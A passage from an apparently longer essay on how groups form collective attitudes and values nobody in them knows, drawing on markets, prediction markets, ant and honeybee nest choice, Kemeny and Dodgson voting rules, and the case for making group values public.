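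Suppose three workshops each want one kilogram of tin. The first would pay up to £30, the second £20 and the third £12. When three kilograms are for sale, all three can buy at £10. If only two kilograms are left, the price rises to between £12 and £20, and the third workshop drops out. Someone who knew all three limits and wanted the tin to go to whoever would pay most would have picked the same two workshops, but each owner needs to know only their own limit and the current price.

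The economist Joseph Schumpeter suggested that when consumers value finished goods, they thereby also value the materials in them. Hayek replied that they don't, because the value of a material such as tin also depends on how much of it there is. He also held that a conclusion follows from a set of facts only for a mind that has all of them. This second claim seems too strong, since a column of figures has a definite total before anyone adds it up. But Hayek was right that showing what the facts imply doesn't explain how people who each know a few of them arrive at the answer.

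It is less clear that a price expresses what a group values. The third workshop may need the tin most but have the least money. A market responds to what people will pay, so it gives more weight to people with more to spend, and few of us would weight a society's values that way. Prices also depend on supply and many other things besides people's values, so the price of tin can double while everyone's preferences stay the same. Hayek described people as pursuing "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", not a common goal.

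### Bets on a single question

Traders in a prediction market all bet on the same question, so their prices come closer to a single group attitude. List calls this behavioural aggregation because the estimate comes from what people do, whereas a pollster asks for opinions and summarises them. In 2012, people thought Barack Obama did worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised presidential debate. The price of a bet on Obama then fell in the Iowa market, without anyone having to calculate how much the traders' confidence had dropped.

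Traders can also make prices consistent without trying to. Suppose a bet that pays a dollar if Obama wins costs 60 cents, and one that pays a dollar if he doesn't costs 35 cents. Anyone can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of getting a dollar. If the prices were 60 and 45 cents, a trader could sell both for $1.05 and pay out only a dollar. People who take these profits push the two prices towards a total of one dollar, as the laws of probability require. List describes this consistency as a by-product of the incentives. The three employees who voted on the electrical guard had no such incentive to make their majority views consistent.

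The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that the price need not be the traders' average opinion. Suppose ten traders have $100 each and stake all of it on whichever side looks profitable. Six of them think a candidate has a 65 per cent chance of winning, and the other four think 10 per cent. The market balances at 60 cents, because the six can then buy 1,000 bets on the candidate with their $600, while the four buy 1,000 bets against at 40 cents each with their $400. The average belief, however, is 43 per cent. Traders who took the price for an average would be wrong about how the market combines their opinions, even though they knew the price.

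List thinks these markets may be good at bringing out scattered information, since the best-informed people expect to profit and so have the most reason to take part. He also warns that they are vulnerable to bubbles, and that traders may bet on what they think other traders believe. The markets also estimate facts, not what anyone wants. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that people vote on their values and bet on how best to achieve them.

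### How ants choose a nest

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rock crevices, so colonies often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2017) describes how a colony does this. Scouts leave the damaged nest and search for new sites. A scout who finds a suitable one goes back and leads another ant to it, a slow procedure called tandem running. The recruit inspects the site for herself and may then recruit others. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, so the number of ants grows faster there. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them, which is much quicker. They also carry the queen and the brood.

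Biologists describe this switch with a formula for the probability that a scout will start carrying when she finds *n* nestmates at the site. As an illustration, take a threshold of 10 ants and a steepness of 4, and suppose that no scout starts carrying to an empty nest:

*n*⁴ ÷ (*n*⁴ + 10⁴)

| Ants at the site | Calculation | Probability of carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 ÷ 10,625 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10,000 ÷ 20,000 | 0.5 |
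| 20 | 160,000 ÷ 170,000 | 0.94 |

A scout at a site with 20 ants is 16 times as likely to start carrying as a scout at a site with 5, though the site has only four times as many ants. (*Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* applies a formula of this kind to fish and treats any steepness of 2 or more as a quorum response.) The scout needs only some sense of how crowded her site is, and doesn't have to know how many ants are gathering elsewhere or which nest the colony will end up in.

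An ant may not have to compare nests either. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, built a model in which each ant has a fixed standard of her own. She accepts the first nest that seems to exceed it, and otherwise keeps searching, with no memory of the nests she has rejected. With the parameters they chose, a visit led an ant to accept the good nest 76 per cent of the time and the poor nest 24 per cent. This rule was enough to reproduce the main patterns from experiments with real colonies. In one of those experiments, the good nest was 120 centimetres away and the poor one 30. Most ants who found the good nest first stayed with it, while those who found the poor one first often moved on.

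Robinson and colleagues also attached radio tags to every worker in six colonies and offered each colony one dark nest, which these ants prefer, and two bright ones. The results strongly suggested that individual ants weren't surveying all the nests and picking the best, although each ant might still have compared a nest with the previous one she had seen.

Stroeymeyt and colleagues examined data from ant colonies that had been free to explore a nest before they needed it. Among the informed ants, the quarter that had visited the nest most, at least 37 times each, had an 89 per cent chance of starting to carry even if no nestmates were there. The chance was 23 per cent for the next quarter and zero for the rest. Because the best-informed ants commit early, later arrivals find a crowded nest and follow them. The best-informed ants therefore have more influence on the colony than others do,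 without any ant having to recognise who they are.

### Colonies and single ants

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave ants a difficult choice between two nests, sometimes adding an unattractive third nest as a decoy. The decoy changed which of the first two nests single ants preferred, but not which one whole colonies preferred. The single ants violated menu independence, the condition that removing an option shouldn't change the ranking of the rest, while the colonies satisfied it in this test. Honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between nectar sources can make the same mistake as the single ants, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The ant result is roughly the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which members with consistent preferences form a group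 with inconsistent ones.

Sasaki and Pratt (2012) found in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* that colonies also cope better than lone ants with many options. They offered ants eight nests, half of them good. According to Science News, ants on their own chose a good nest 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two nests, so none had too much to take in.

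However, colonies don't always choose better than single ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies were more likely than single ants to pick the better nest when the difference was small, but less likely when it was large. This may be because the feedback that amplifies small differences can also lock a colony into a bad choice. Under the formula for carrying, if 20 ants happen to gather early at the poor nest while only 5 have found the good one, the next scout to reach the poor nest will almost certainly start carrying.

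*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows with a model that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change which one a group that relies on feedback prefers. The comparison with single ants needs some caution, because workers rarely choose a nest alone in nature. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that evolution has not shaped them to do so, although they can compare nests directly when they have to.

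A colony's response can also depend on how many members it has, even if the members are alike. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) warmed the ground under colonies of another species until they left the nest. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures. If a colony's tolerance for heat were the average of its members' tolerances, adding more of the same ants would make no difference. They explain the effect with a model in which ants excite others nearby and inhibit the colony as a whole. We would therefore need to know a colony's size and how its ants affect one another, as well as how much heat each ant can bear, to predict when the colony will leave.

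### Honeybee swarms

A honeybee swarm looking for a home relies on even fewer informed members. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most of the bees never visit any site, and most of the others visit only one. A returning scout performs a waggle dance that tells other bees where her site is. In a model of this process that List (2009) describes, scouts dance longer for better sites. More bees then visit those sites and dance for them too, until nearly all the dancing is for one site and the swarm moves there.

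In *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose a nest site by offering them five nest boxes, one excellent and four acceptable. The swarms chose the best box in four of five trials. No bee had to know how the five boxes compared, because different scouts could examine different boxes at the same time.

These insects show that a group can reach a good decision when no member knows the alternatives, the rule or the likely result. But they are a special case because, as Robinson and colleagues point out, all the ants share the aim of agreeing on a good nest quickly. They differ only in what they have found. Ana and Chloe could know everything about the park and the clinic and still want different things. Ants and bees are therefore much better evidence that groups can combine scattered information than that they can combine conflicting values.

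### When every ballot is known

Sometimes the difficulty is only in the calculation. Suppose a committee of twelve ranks the three projects and leaves all its ballots open on a table:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Park | Library | Clinic |
| 4 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| 3 | Clinic | Park | Library |

The park beats the library by 8 votes to 4, the library beats the clinic by 9 to 3, and the clinic beats the park by 7 to 5, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

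The mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter puts two options in the opposite order. The order park, library, clinic has 4 + 3 + 7 = 14 disagreements, and the other five possible orders have between 16 and 22, so the park wins. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed choosing the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on individual ballots to become the Condorcet winner. The park needs two swaps, the library three and the clinic four.

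Three options can be ranked in six orders, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A good algorithm doesn't check them one by one, but John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winner under either rule is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If any method found every Kemeny or Dodgson winner that quickly, every problem in NP would also be in P. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists think they are, which would mean that no such method exists.

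The winner is still easy to find in many real elections. If one option beats every other in pairwise votes, both rules choose it, and anyone can find it by counting. Cycles are rare in large elections, so the hard cases probably are too. The difficulty comes from the number of options, and with only a few, both rules stay manageable however many people vote.

If a committee adopts Kemeny's rule, the ballots may determine a winner that nobody can work out in time, even if every ballot is known. The committee then can't follow that result. It could use a shortcut that usually comes close, but it would be acting on the shortcut's answer, which may be different. Ants don't have to calculate a result before acting on it, because the colony's decision is whatever their recruiting and carrying lead to.

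### Is an unknown value only an observer's description?

Someone might object that a value nobody in the group knows is only an observer's description of the group, not the group's own value. List accepts this for many aggregate attitudes, which affect what happens only under further conditions, such as when an outsider acts on them or an institution gives them a function. The total of the slips in the residents' unopened box is an example, because it doesn't affect what anyone does.

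A colony's preference for dark nests makes a difference whether or not a biologist is watching, and observers can be wrong about what a colony prefers. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) gave ten colonies choices between nests that differed in brightness, height and entrance width. As the researchers expected, colonies nearly always chose a dark, low nest with a narrow entrance over a bright, tall one with a wide entrance. But when two nests differed only in height, colonies tended to choose the lower one, although earlier studies had suggested they would prefer the taller. Ten colonies are too few to settle what these ants prefer, but the researchers could hardly have been surprised by the colonies' preferences if those preferences were just the researchers' own constructions.

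Whether a group would still act on a value if circumstances changed is a better test than whether anyone knows the value. Colonies can pass this test, since they find the good nest even when researchers place it further away than a poor one. A stampede fails because, although people in it influence one another's direction, the crowd won't turn towards an exit's new position when someone moves the exit. Markets are harder to classify. The price of tin affects many decisions, but the buyers aren't pursuing any outcome together, so the price seems better described as a signal that they use for their own ends.

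Organisations can also act on attitudes that most of their members have never considered. For List, a corporate attitude is any internal state of an organisation that guides its actions as beliefs and desires guide a person's. In his example of a state and its intelligence services, citizens may all know that their state is an agent and still be unaware of much that it believes or wants.

Some officials in List's example do know what the state is acting on. It would be stranger for a group to follow a value that no member has worked out. In a hospital, for example, the admissions staff might keep beds free for emergencies, the schedulers might cancel routine operations first, and the buyers might stock up on emergency supplies. The hospital would then consistently put emergencies ahead of routine care, even though each department was following its own rule and nobody had compared the two.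 We could test whether the hospital values emergency care more by seeing what happens when one department starts to favour routine patients. If the others object or adjust until emergencies come first again, the priority belongs to the hospital in a fairly strong sense. If nothing corrects the change, the three rules just happened to favour emergencies, and the hospital's priority is only an observer's summary of them.

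### Should a group's values be public to its members?

If people create a value by joint commitment, as Gilbert describes, they must all know about it at the start. Requiring this of all group values would rule out too much, including most of what a state does in secret. It is more plausible as a moral demand that groups should not impose values their members have no way of knowing, because people can't object to a priority they have never heard of, or vote out whoever chose it. Rawls, for example, thought that in a well-ordered society everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do.

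A shared wish may also have no effect unless people make it public. List recalls Mackie's study of the campaign against footbinding in China, in which parents joined associations and publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that privately hated the custom could not safely drop it alone, since the daughter might then be unable to marry. The pledges showed such families that their daughters could still find husbands. If every family had kept its opposition private, the custom could have continued even with the same total amount of opposition.

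Supporters of publicity still have to say what should be public. A secret ballot hides each member's preferences from the others but makes the rule and the result public, and most people think that is an advantage. An intelligence service has to hide some results as well. A state can publish the law that authorises the service and let a few legislators see the rest, but other citizens then have to trust those legislators.

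A group that cares about publicity also has a reason to avoid rules whose results are hard to check. If a committee adds up ratings, any member can repeat the sum. If it uses Kemeny's rule with many options, a clerk can easily count a ranking's disagreements with the ballots, but showing that no other ranking has fewer may be very hard. The members could know the rule and every ballot and still have to trust the result without checking it.

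Hayek would have resisted any demand that people understand the whole process, because he thought we constantly benefit from rules and practices whose meaning we don't understand. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things we can do without thinking about them. This is a good reason not to require tin buyers to understand the tin market, but the argument is weaker for values that a group imposes on people. A workshop owner who doesn't know why tin has become expensive can still switch to another metal. A patient whose hospital keeps cancelling their routine operation, however, will find it hard to argue against a priority that nobody has stated.
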